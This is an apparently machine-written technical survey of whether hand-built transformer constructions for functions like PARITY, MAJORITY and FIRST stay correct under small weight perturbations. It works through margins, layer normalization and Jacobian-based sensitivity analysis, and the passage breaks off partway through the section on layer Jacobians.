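# Whether hand-built transformers stay correct when their weights are slightly changed, and what that says about trained models

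## Hand-built transformers and what it means for one to survive a perturbation

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a vector for each position. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Weights normally come from training, in which an optimizer starts from random values and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers can also write the weights by hand, or compile them from a program, and then prove that the network computes a chosen function. Such a network is called a *construction*.

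The proof holds for one exact setting of the weights, and weights in use are seldom exact. Computers round them, analog hardware holds them as noisy physical quantities, and further training moves them. Rounding alone can do damage. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write the weights of small game-playing networks, and switching the convolutions to a coarser number format changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 networks tested. Those networks were convolutional, but like hand-built transformers, they had untrained weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) treats tolerance to weight noise as an engineering goal and tests its training methods on simulated analog hardware. Fragility also matters in theory, because if only very delicate weights compute a function, training may have trouble finding them.

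### What a transformer computes

Let the input be a string of $n$ bits, $x = x_1 \dots x_n$, with an end marker at position $n+1$. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, and Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, describe the network in almost the same terms. Each symbol has a vector of $d$ numbers, each position has another, and the network starts by adding the two. This sum is the embedding:

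$$y_i^{(0)} = e(x_i) + p_i$$

A stack of $L$ layers then rewrites these vectors, which are the network's intermediate activations. Within a layer, an attention head scores how much position $j$ matters to position $i$, using a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$:

$$a_{ij} = (K y_j)^\top (Q y_i)$$

Many implementations also divide by $\sqrt{d}$, a factor that a hand-written $K$ can absorb. The softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

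$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{\exp a_{ij}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n+1} \exp a_{is}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is an average, with these shares, of what a value matrix $V$ extracts from each position:

$$b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n+1} \hat a_{ij}\, V y_j$$

Every position gets a nonzero share of attention, however low its score, so a head that should read only one position always gives some weight to the others. On a long input, those small shares add up.

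A layer may have several heads, each with its own matrices. The layer adds their outputs to $y_i$, which gives a vector $u_i$, and a feedforward layer, identical at every position, processes the result:

$$v_i = u_i + W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 u_i + \beta_1) + \beta_2$$

Layer normalization then recenters the vector and divides it by its own spread:

$$y_i^{\text{next}} = \frac{v_i - \operatorname{mean}(v_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(v_i) + \varepsilon}}$$

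The mean and variance run over the $d$ entries of that one vector. The constant $\varepsilon$, often $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. Some theorists set it to zero, and some constructions leave the whole step out. After the last layer the network computes a single number from the vector at the end marker:

$$T_\theta(x) = w^\top y_{n+1}^{(L)} + w_0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A positive $T_\theta(x)$, called the logit, means "yes" and a negative one means "no".

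### Why people write weights by hand

One use of hand-built transformers is to prove that transformers can compute a given function, by exhibiting weights that compute it. Which functions transformers can compute is a question of *expressivity*. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) settled an open question this way by constructing a two-layer transformer that decides whether a bit string of any length has an odd number of ones.

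Filling in matrices entry by entry is slow, and the result is hard to read. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A "select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, which corresponds to the attention scores. An "aggregate" averages a sequence over the marked positions, which corresponds to the value step. Elementwise arithmetic stands in for the feedforward layer. To find what fraction of the input is the letter "a", a program selects all positions and averages a sequence that has 1 wherever the letter is "a" and 0 elsewhere, which takes a single head. A reader can check such a program in a minute, and the RASP compiler determines how many layers and heads it needs.

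RASP is an idealization, though, and Chiang and Cholak point out that a RASP program does not by itself prove that a transformer exists. The aggregate operation averages evenly over the selected positions and gives the rest zero weight, which a softmax cannot do. RASP also takes its elementwise operations as given, without translating them into feedforward weights.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler traces a program into a graph of operations and works out which values each one can take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights from a hand-engineered library. Feedforward blocks are lookup tables or piecewise linear approximations, and attention blocks implement the selectors. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own directions in the activation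 vector, orthogonal to those of all other variables. For a program that tracks the fraction of "x" tokens so far, the compiled network uses 14-dimensional vectors, with 12 dimensions holding the input embeddings. Tracr's networks have no layer normalization, so a finding about how much noise they tolerate does not carry over to an architecture that has it.

Lindner and colleagues wanted these networks as a known ground truth for interpretability research. Researchers try to recover the algorithm inside a trained network, but they usually have no right answer to check their results against. For a compiled network, the right answer is the source program. Lindner and colleagues concede that the compiled models are "not necessarily realistic", but say that training could in principle produce them.

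More recently, language models have begun to do some of the weight-writing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) calls this weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose model reads or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. Part of the appeal is that written weights might serve as a starting point for training, an idea Lehmann set out to test. Hobbyists also set weights by hand. In *Teaser*, a forum post, a user called MadHatter reports setting transformer weights by inspection for toy language tasks, including English-to-French translation on about 150 sentences, and hopes that a model understood in full detail would help alignment research.

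### Existence, robustness and learnability

A construction shows that some $\theta$ makes $T_\theta$ compute the target function $f$. It does not show that weights near $\theta$ also compute $f$ (*robustness*), or that training from a random start arrives at weights that compute $f$ (*learnability*). Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A transformer that solves a task can exist even when training fails to find one. Chiang and Cholak proved that their odd-count transformer exists, then tried many settings to train transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads on the same task, and failed. Lehmann found a similar gap in networks that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, had both designed and filled with weights. With those weights, the networks solved 89% of game episodes on levels GPT-6 Astra had not seen. Networks with the same wiring, trained in the ordinary way from random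 weights, solved 1%. Lehmann attributes this partly to the designs, many of which give the optimizer no gradient at the start, and does not claim that they are impossible to learn.

Even when training succeeds, it may find different weights from the hand-built ones. Weiss and colleagues report that trained transformers only occasionally reach the RASP solution. They trained one transformer to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens appear as often as it does. The model reached 99.9% test accuracy and reproduced the RASP program's attention patterns, but it had been trained on those patterns as well as the answers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) restricts RASP to a smaller language, RASP-L, which is meant to capture what transformers learn rather than everything they can represent.

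A commenter on *Teaser* describes coding a network by hand to act optimally in a small grid world. Gradient descent later found a very different algorithm for the same task. The hand-coded network gave rival actions almost equal values, because the commenter cared only about their ranking. The training loss had pushed the trained network's values further apart. Both networks chose the right actions, but a much smaller disturbance at the output is enough to reverse a choice in the hand-coded one.

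### PARITY, MAJORITY and FIRST

Three functions of a bit string recur in this literature. PARITY outputs 1 when the number of ones is even. Chiang and Cholak define it to output 1 when the number is odd, which only swaps the two answers. MAJORITY outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are ones. FIRST outputs the first bit.

They differ in how much hangs on a single bit. Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The average sensitivity of $f$ is the expected number of single flips that change its output, over random strings:

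$$\operatorname{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} \#\{\, i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

For PARITY, flipping any single bit of any string changes the answer, so the value is $n$. For FIRST, only flipping the first bit changes the answer, so the value is 1.

MAJORITY takes a little counting. On most strings no single flip matters, because one side leads by several bits. Suppose $n$ is even. A string with exactly $n/2$ ones changes its answer when any of its $n/2$ zeros flips. A string with $n/2 + 1$ ones changes its answer when any of those ones flips. All other strings contribute nothing. Adding up both groups gives

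$$\operatorname{as}_n(\text{MAJORITY}) = \frac{n}{2^n}\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}},$$

which is of the order of $\sqrt{n}$: about 3.5 at length 20 and about 36 at length 2,000.

Average sensitivity depends only on the function, so it is the same for any set of weights that computes that function. It concerns noise on the input rather than on the weights. Flipping an input bit can change the correct answer, and a construction for PARITY must change its output every time, but changing a weight leaves the correct answer for every string the same, so the output must stay on the same side of zero. The error in a perturbed weight is also the same at every position and on every string, so there is no reason to expect the resulting errors at different positions to cancel, as independent errors in the bits might. Still, Hahn and Rofin proved that high average sensitivity forces a transformer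 to be fragile to weight noise on long inputs.

### Stating the test

The margin of a construction on a string is the distance from its logit to the nearest value that would count as wrong. With the boundary at zero, the quantity to watch is

$$m_\theta(x) = (2f(x) - 1)\, T_\theta(x),$$

which is positive exactly when the answer is right. A stricter tester can ask for more than a positive value. Kövér and colleagues accept "yes" only if the logit is at least some $\xi > 0$ and "no" only if it is at most $-\xi$, and count anything in between as no answer. The margin is then what remains of $m_\theta(x)$ above $\xi$. With noise $\Delta$ on the weights, a construction survives at length $n$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

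$$\Pr_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\, m_{\theta + \Delta}(x) \geq \xi \ \text{ for all } x \in \{0,1\}^n \,\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Almost everything in this line is a choice, and the verdict can depend on each.

The effect of a weight change can depend on its direction as well as its size. Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ on $M$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{M}$, but most of it points in directions that hardly affect the output. For small changes, an adversary choosing a change of the same length can move the output about $\sqrt{M}$ times as far as the noise typically does, or about 100 times as far when $M$ is 10,000. Random noise is a fair model of imprecise hardware, but a guarantee must cover the worst case. A training step is neither random nor worst-case, because the gradient sets its direction. In Lehmann's fixed network, the direction mattered little.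 Success fell from 51% of episodes to 4% at the first checkpoint of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and to 6% after a random update of the same size.

The scale of the noise can be absolute or relative, and absolute noise depends on bookkeeping that the function itself does not reflect. Multiply $Q$ by 10 and divide $K$ by 10, and every attention score stays the same. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) uses rescalings of this sort to check that its method for comparing models is not fooled by them. Yet noise of a fixed $\sigma$ on $K$ now reaches the scores through a $Q$ ten times as large, so one version of the network may pass the test and the other fail. The same paper adds noise in proportion to each matrix's own standard deviation,

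$$W + \gamma \operatorname{std}(W)\, Z, \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

and that removes the discrepancy. Relative noise has an oddity of its own for hand-written weights. A matrix of zeros receives none at all, and one very large entry brings heavy noise to every other entry in its matrix.

Another choice is whether to perturb weights that are exactly zero, which make up about 97% of the written weights in Lehmann's fixed network. Noise of one ten-millionth of each tensor's root mean square cut success from 51% to 31% when applied to all entries, and to 45% when applied only to the nonzero ones. At a thousand times that noise, the difference was small, with success at 5% for all entries and 8% for nonzero entries only. Perturbing a zero creates a connection that the author left out on purpose. That is unfair to an implementation that stores only the nonzero entries, but fair if the question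 is what happens once training resumes. Hahn and Rofin leave positional encodings out of the perturbation because implementers often freeze them and because their number grows with $n$.

Whether the network must be right on all inputs or only on average matters most for a function like MAJORITY. If the noise shifts the decision threshold by one count, the network might misclassify only the strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. At length 2,000, these make up 1.8% of all strings, so the perturbed network would be 98% accurate but still fail the test as written above.

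Length can reverse the verdict on its own. In Chiang and Cholak's construction for FIRST, the position that produces the answer gives the first bit an attention score of $c$ and every other position a score of 0. The value is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ at the first bit and zero elsewhere. The softmax dilutes it:

$$T_\theta(x) = \pm\,\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^c}{e^c + n}$$

With $c = 1$, the margin is 0.060 at length 20 and 0.00068 at length 2,000. Noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ on the output bias $w_0$ alone therefore breaks the construction in about two of every billion draws at length 20 and in 95% of draws at length 2,000. When it breaks, the network gives the same answer to every string. Chiang and Cholak fix this by multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, which keeps the logit's absolute value above ¼ at every length, so the weakness comes from this construction and its architecture,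 not from FIRST itself.

A bound on how far the output moves therefore does not by itself show that a transformer survives a perturbation. Kövér and colleagues show that with $\varepsilon > 0$ and weights confined to a bounded region, a small change to the weights moves the logit by at most a fixed multiple of its size, on every string of every length. In the same setting, however, no choice of weights keeps a fixed margin $\xi$ on long inputs for any function whose answer on those inputs can depend on a single bit.

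Published tests differ on nearly all of these points. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive learning guarantees from a construction without layer normalization and average the loss at one fixed length, while Hahn and Rofin let the length grow without limit.

| Work | Change to the weights | Weights left alone | Inputs | Length | What the test measures |
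|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Rofin | Random direction, fixed total size | Positional encodings | Average over random strings | Grows without limit | Mean squared change in the output |
| Lintilhac and Shaikh | Gaussian noise of size σ | None | Average over the training set | Fixed | Expected squared loss |
| Lehmann | Noise relative to each tensor's root mean square | None, or the exact zeros | Episodes on unseen game levels | Fixed frame size | Share of episodes solved |

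The order in which a tester takes limits matters as much as the noise. At a fixed length there are finitely many strings, so an exact construction has a smallest margin. If the output varies continuously with the weights, some $\sigma$ is therefore small enough to leave every answer intact with high probability, and the informative figure is how large that $\sigma$ can be. Hahn and Rofin take the limit of long inputs first and then shrink the perturbation. In that order, a construction whose tolerance decreases with length can fail for every size of noise, even though it would pass for some size at each fixed length.

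## Why exact weights fail: counting, comparing and magnifying

Chiang and Cholak's transformer for PARITY has two layers and stores a vector of nine numbers at each position. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) later proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that two is the fewest layers that can compute PARITY. The network is small enough that its weak points can be found with simple arithmetic, and most of them recur in constructions for other functions.

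### How the PARITY transformer works

Chiang and Cholak put the marker at position 0, so $n$ bits give $N = n + 1$ positions. The logit should be positive when the number of ones, $k$, is odd and negative when it is even. Each position $i$ starts with five numbers: three flags for whether the symbol is a 0, a 1 or the marker, the relative position $i/N$, and $(-1)^i$.

To count the ones, the first layer uses an attention head whose query and key matrices are all zeros, so every position gets the same attention weight, $1/N$. Averaging the flag for ones gives $k/N$, where $k$ is the number of ones, and averaging the flag for the marker gives $1/N$. Because attention can only average, the network gets the fraction of ones, not their number.

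The feedforward part of the same layer marks the position whose number equals the count. At each position it compares $k/N$ with $i/N$, using three hidden units:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)\Big]$$

As a function of $i$, this expression is a tent that rises from zero at $k-1$ to $1/N$ at $k$ and falls back to zero at $k+1$, so on whole numbers it is nonzero only at $i = k$. For a string with seven ones, the only nonzero value is at position 7. Chiang and Cholak adapted the idea from a 1986 feedforward network by Rumelhart and colleagues, which has one hidden unit for each possible count and therefore works at only one length. The transformer uses its positions in place of those hidden units, so the same weights work at any length.

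The second layer finds out whether the mark sits at an odd or an even position. Two heads average the marks, one with scores of $+c$ at odd positions and $-c$ at even ones, the other with the signs reversed, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. When $N$ is even, the two heads' shares at position $i$ differ by $(-1)^{i+1}\,2\tanh(c)/N$, which gives

$$T = \frac{2\tanh c}{N}\sum_i (-1)^{i+1} m_i = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{N^2}.$$

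When $N$ is odd, the formula is longer, but the sign is still correct. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits with perfect accuracy.

The margin is tiny, however, because it includes two factors of $1/N$, one from the height of the mark and one from attention spread over all positions. With $c = 1$ and $N = 100$, the margin is 0.00015, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.50004. Noise of $\sigma = 0.001$ on the output bias alone exceeds that margin in 88% of draws.

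Layer normalization can enlarge the output. Chiang and Cholak first store every number together with its negative, so that the mean is zero and normalization only rescales the vector. Rescaling by a positive factor changes no decision, because the feedforward layers have no bias terms. An extra layer then cancels every entry except the logit $s$ and its negative, and normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ stretches what remains to unit variance, however small $s$ is:

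$$(s,\,-s,\,0,\dots,0)\;\longmapsto\;\left(\pm\sqrt{d/2},\;\mp\sqrt{d/2},\;0,\dots,0\right)$$

The doubled vectors have 18 entries, so the output is $\pm 3$ at every length, and a larger output weight can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization can magnify by at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon} \approx 316$. If we ignore the milder rescalings in earlier layers, this turns 0.00015 into 0.048. In Chiang and Cholak's measurements, the loss does not depend on length when $\varepsilon = 0$, but when $\varepsilon > 0$ it still climbs toward one bit per string, the same as random guessing.

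### Counting: half a position is enough

Chiang and Cholak took the version with $\varepsilon = 0$ and varied a single weight, the entry of the first value matrix that computes $k/N$. At the correct value of 1, accuracy is perfect and the loss is zero. Around that value, the loss oscillates so rapidly that they think gradient descent would have difficulty recovering the solution even after a small perturbation.

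The oscillation follows from the tent. If the weight is $1 + \delta$, the network compares $k(1+\delta)/N$ with the unchanged ruler $i/N$, and the peak of the tent moves by $k\delta$ positions. At $k = 100$, an error of 1% puts it at position 101, and an even count becomes odd. The trouble starts earlier. At an error of 0.5% the peak lies halfway between positions 100 and 101, each gets half a mark, and the two heads cancel. In general, before the final normalization,

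$$T(\delta) = \Lambda(k\delta)\; T(0),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a zigzag that equals $+1$ at even whole numbers and $-1$ at odd ones, with straight lines between. The formula holds until the peak runs off the end of the string. At $k = 100$ an error of 2% gives the right answer again.

A random string of 1,000 bits has about 500 ones, give or take 16, so as $\delta$ grows, the answers for nearly all such strings become wrong, and then right again, at about the same values of $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1\%$ accuracy is close to chance, at 0.2% almost every answer is wrong, and at 0.4% almost every answer is right. These swings fade only when $\delta$ reaches a few percent, where strings with different counts no longer become right or wrong at the same time. Normalization makes the wrong answers add much more to the loss. Without it, a logit of $-0.00015$ with the wrong sign adds hardly more loss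 than a correct one. With normalization and $\varepsilon = 0$, that logit becomes $-3$, or larger in magnitude, depending on the output weight.

The false solutions also depend on length. A weight 0.4% too large is nearly perfect on strings of 1,000 bits, where it moves the mark by two positions, but nearly always wrong on strings of 500 bits, where it moves the mark by one. An optimizer that settles into the nearest low point of the loss can therefore find a weight that fits strings of one length but fails at another.

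Chiang and Cholak tried to train a transformer on PARITY from scratch and failed. Their basic setup kept the construction's positional encodings and had 16-dimensional vectors, 64 hidden units in each feedforward layer and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. The oscillating loss is a plausible explanation for the failure, but it is the loss along one line through one solution, and other solutions could be easier to reach. Hahn and Rofin later trained transformers that fit PARITY at fixed lengths of up to 30 bits, though they also proved that every transformer for PARITY becomes fragile as strings get longer.

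Other weights in the counting step are about as sensitive. The tent is flat to the left of $k$ only because the three hidden units cancel exactly there. If the coefficient $-2$ becomes $-(2+\eta)$, every position $i$ below $k$ has a remainder of $-\eta(k-i)/N$. The second layer adds these remainders with alternating signs, and for even $k$ and even $N$ the logit is multiplied by $1 - \eta k/2$. At $k = 100$, a coefficient of $-2.02$, again an error of 1%, brings the logit to zero. The failure is different, however, because past that point the network classifies large even counts as odd but still classifies odd counts correctly, so accuracy on long random strings falls to about half and stays there.

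### Comparing: positions that should not matter

Neither head in the second layer concentrates its attention on position $k$. With $c = 1$, a head gives a favored position about 7.4 times as much attention as a disfavored one, but each position's share is still on the order of $1/N$. The comparison works because all the unmarked positions hold exactly zero.

Suppose the first head's value matrix, which should extract only the mark, also picks up the alternating entry $(-1)^i$ with a small weight $\eta$. In the construction that weight is zero. For even $N$, the head's average of $(-1)^i$ is $-\tanh c$, so

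$$T = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{N^2} - \eta\tanh c.$$

Any $\eta$ above $2/N^2$ outweighs the signal, whatever $c$ is, and the network answers "even" for every string. This limit is 0.0002 at 100 positions and 0.000002 at 1,000. The counting weight tolerates an error of about $1/n$ on typical strings, far more than this zero weight does. A test that perturbs only the nonzero weights would therefore miss the more sensitive weight.

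Chiang and Cholak examined the same kind of leakage in FIRST. Their exact solution keeps every value except the first at zero, so leakage cannot reverse the answer. Training starts from random embeddings, which make exact zeros unlikely. They therefore analyzed a one-layer variant in which every position contributes, with $+\tfrac12$ for a one and $-\tfrac12$ for a zero or the marker. The first bit has a score of $c$ and everything else a score of 0:

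$$T = \frac{(e^c - 1)\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(k - \tfrac{N}{2}\right)}{e^c + N - 1}$$

The first term in the numerator is the signal, and the second is leakage, which grows with the surplus of ones or zeros in the whole string. The network is right on every string only if $e^c$ exceeds $N - 1$, so a head strong enough for short strings can fail on long ones. With $e^c = 11$, it classifies all strings of 10 bits correctly, but only about 64% of random strings of 1,000 bits. Chiang and Cholak found a similar pattern in trained transformers. Those trained on FIRST at length 10 did barely better than chance at length 1,000, and those trained at lengths of 30, 100 and 300 were not perfectly accurate at that length either.

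Multiplying the attention scores by $\log N$ replaces $e^c$ with $N^c$, which grows with the number of competing positions. With this change, transformers trained at any of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000. Chiang and Cholak also tested the change on a small English-to-Vietnamese translation task. When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It had no significant effect when training and test sentences had the same lengths.

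Logarithmic scaling limits leakage but doesn't remove it. In the one-layer variant with $c = 1$, the logit is close to $\pm\tfrac14$ on a typical long string, but only about $1/(4N)$ on a string with a single 1 followed only by zeros. Setting $c = 2$ keeps the logit near $\tfrac12$ even on that string. The scaling has no comparable benefit for PARITY, whose second-layer heads have to attend to every position. It could only raise $\tanh c$ from 0.76 toward 1.

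### Magnifying: errors grow with the signal

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits layer normalization into a fixed linear map, a division by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, and a constant shift. A signal and an error in the same vector go through the same map and the same division, so their ratio doesn't change. Magnification therefore protects the answer only against errors introduced after it. Once the output is $\pm 3$, noise of 0.001 on the output bias is harmless, but a counting error from the first layer has been magnified along with the signal.

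Magnification also adds a new source of error, because the extra layer has to cancel 16 of the 18 entries before normalization. One of them is the marker's flag, which equals 1 at the output position. If the weight that cancels it is $-0.999$ instead of $-1$, it leaves a remainder of 0.001, more than six times the size of $s$ at $N = 100$. Normalization then subtracts a mean that is no longer zero and divides by a standard deviation that comes mostly from the remainder. The outputs shrink from $\pm 3$ to $+0.41$ for odd counts and $-0.89$ for even ones. If the remainder exceeds 0.0027, the mean is larger than $s$ and every string is classified as "even".

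Hahn and Rofin measure how much magnification a network uses on a given string. In each layer, they take the largest factor $1/\sqrt{\operatorname{var} + \varepsilon}$ over all positions and add 1 for technical convenience. The product of these values over the layers is the layer-norm blowup, which bounds the combined magnification from input to output. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and one normalization per layer, the blowup can reach about 100,000 in two layers, enough to turn an error of one millionth at the start into an error of 0.1.

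A construction can avoid layer normalization and still have a large margin. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compute PARITY with four layers and no normalization. Their positional encoding, unlike $i/N$, does not depend on the length of the string. One attention head puts nearly all its weight on position $k$, because the score there exceeds every other score by a margin that grows at least as fast as $n^6$. The value at position $i$ is $(-1)^i$, so the head's output is close to $\pm 1$ on long strings.

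Their network's large margin protects against noise near the output but not against errors in the count. The network locates position $k$ through the reciprocal $1/k$, and 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001. According to their formulas, at $k = 100$ a relative error of about 0.002% in the intermediate activation that carries the count is enough to move the peak of attention halfway to the next position. Chiang and Cholak's network is less sensitive to miscounting, with a corresponding figure of 0.5%.

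### The same miscount in MAJORITY

MAJORITY also depends on a count, but it asks only which side of a threshold the count is on. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compute it with one layer and one head, which averages the bits and subtracts a threshold. For even $n$ the logit is

$$T = \frac{k}{n} - \frac12 - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

Suppose the counting weight is 2% too small. The network then outputs "yes" only when more than about 51% of the bits are ones, instead of more than 50%. At $n = 100$ it misclassifies only strings with exactly 51 ones, about 8% of random strings. At $n = 10{,}000$ it misclassifies strings with 5,001 to 5,102 ones, about 48% of all strings. The number of ones typically differs from $n/2$ by only 50, so raising the threshold by about 100 changes nearly every "yes" to "no".

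The same 2% error in the PARITY transformer reverses nearly every answer at $n = 100$, because most strings have about 50 ones and their marks move by about one position. At $n = 10{,}000$, about half the answers are wrong. On average over random strings, MAJORITY tolerates a miscount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while PARITY tolerates only one of order $1/n$.

That advantage disappears if the network must be right on every string. A string with $n/2 + 1$ ones has a margin of $1/(2n)$. If the counting weight is too small by slightly more than $1/n$, the network misclassifies that string, so the tolerance is of the same order as for PARITY.

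### What to inspect in any construction

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects standard techniques for writing transformer weights and describes where many of them are only approximate. The following checks are based on its notes and the calculations above.

- Find every stored count. Activations usually have an upper bound, so constructions tend to store a count $C$ as $C/n$, and neighboring counts are then only $1/n$ apart. Divide half the smallest gap that matters by the largest stored value to get the relative error the count can tolerate.

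- Look at every comparison. A ReLU feedforward layer cannot jump from 0 to 1, so it climbs a ramp of some width $w$, as the difference of two steep lines: $\max(0,x)/w - \max(0,x-w)/w$. No activation should land on the ramp. A narrow ramp has its own cost, because with $w = 0.001$ and $x = 1$, an error of 0.1% in one of the two slopes changes the output by 1. Lookup tables with flat steps can absorb small errors in their inputs, but they rely on similar cancellations.

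- Check how the network represents true and false. The values 0 and 1 have a fixed gap between them. A scheme in which any negative number means false and any positive number means true has none, so the two can drift together as inputs get longer.

- For each head that should read one position, compute the gap $g$ between the highest attention score and the next. The softmax shares then differ from perfect selection by at most $2ne^{-g}$ in total. Keeping that below ¼ takes a gap of $\log 8n$, or about 9 at length 1,000.

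- Check whether the gap shrinks with length. One lookup method that Yang and colleagues describe encodes position $i$ by normalizing the vector $(i, 1, -i, -1)$. A query for position 100 then scores 4 at position 100 and only 0.00000002 less at position 101, a difference too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to register.

- List the weights that must be exactly zero and the pairs that must cancel exactly. For each, find the largest activation that an error would let through. Canceling a residual connection, the path that adds a layer's input to its output, is a common case. The remainder is proportional to the number that should have vanished.

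- At each layer normalization, find the smallest standard deviation of the input over all strings and compare it with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Normalization acts on the whole vector, so Yang and colleagues amplify a small difference by first clipping every entry to the same small size. An entry that escapes the clipping dominates the result.

- Check the size of the positional encodings. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' includes $i^{10}$, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000 and exceeds the range of 32-bit numbers after about 7,000 positions. A stray weight on such an entry swamps everything else in the vector.

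- Follow each error to the output. Yang and colleagues show that feedforward layers, attention layers and layer normalization with $\varepsilon > 0$ each multiply a small incoming error by at most some constant, as long as activations stay bounded. The product of these constants along the path, times the initial error, has to stay below the margin.

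## Computing first-order sensitivity with Jacobians, layer by layer

The calculations above changed one weight at a time and followed the error to the output. A derivative gives the same information for every weight at once. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights,

$$T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta T_\theta(x) \cdot \Delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta T_\theta(x)$ lists the partial derivative of the output with respect to each weight. If each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then to first order the change in the output is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\,\|\nabla_\theta T_\theta(x)\|$. Comparing this standard deviation with the margin gives a first estimate of whether the answer on $x$ stays correct. An adversary who can change the weights by a vector of length at most $r$ can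 move the output by up to about $r\,\|\nabla_\theta T_\theta(x)\|$. The squared norm of the gradient is a sum over weights, so it splits into one term per weight matrix, and the largest term identifies the matrix to which the output is most sensitive.

### Working back from the output

We can write the network as a chain of stages $z_0 \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K$, where $z_0$ holds the embeddings and $z_K$ is the logit. Each stage computes $z_\ell$ from $z_{\ell-1}$ and its own weights $\theta_\ell$.

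1. Run the network on $x$ and keep every intermediate activation.
2. For each stage, write down the Jacobian of its output with respect to its input, $J_\ell = \partial z_\ell / \partial z_{\ell-1}$, and with respect to its weights, $B_\ell = \partial z_\ell / \partial \theta_\ell$.
3. Start from $g_K = 1$ and work backwards with $g_{\ell-1} = g_\ell J_\ell$. The row vector $g_\ell$ then holds the derivative of the logit with respect to every entry of $z_\ell$.
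4. Read off the gradient for the weights of stage $\ell$ as $g_\ell B_\ell$.

Activations and weights are usually matrices, so the derivative of one with respect to the other needs a convention for arranging its entries. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, read each matrix row by row into one long vector. The Jacobian is then a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. Multiplying the layers' Jacobians starting from the output saves work, because each step multiplies a single row by a matrix. Training software does the same in backpropagation.

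Many stages simply multiply the vector $y_i$ at each position by a weight matrix $W$. For these, the last step gives

$$\nabla_W T = \sum_i g_i^\top y_i^\top ,$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to $W y_i$. Each position's contribution to a weight's gradient is a product of two numbers: how strongly the logit depends on the entry the weight feeds into, and how large the activation is that the weight reads. The weight's own value does not appear, so a weight of zero can have a large gradient. Chiang and Cholak's PARITY transformer has one. The zero weight that would let the alternating entry $(-1)^i$ into the second layer has a gradient of $-\tanh c$. At $c = 1$ and 100 positions, that is 5,000 times the margin.

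### Jacobians of the individual layers

**Softmax.** Let $p$ be the vector of attention shares that the softmax computes from the scores $a$. Differentiating the formula for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial a_j} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top .$$

Every row of this matrix sums to zero, because adding the same amount to all scores changes nothing.

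**Attention head.** Suppose the head averages the vectors $v_j$ into $b = \sum_j p_j v_j$. A small change in the values and scores moves the average by

$$\delta b = \sum_j p_j\,\delta v_j + \sum_j p_j\,(v_j - b)\,\delta a_j .$$

The second sum contains all the effects of the query and key matrices. It is zero if one position has all the attention or if all the attended positions hold the same value. It is largest when the head splits its attention between positions with different values. If the head splits its attention equally between two positions with values 1 and 0, raising either score by a small amount moves the average by a quarter of that amount.

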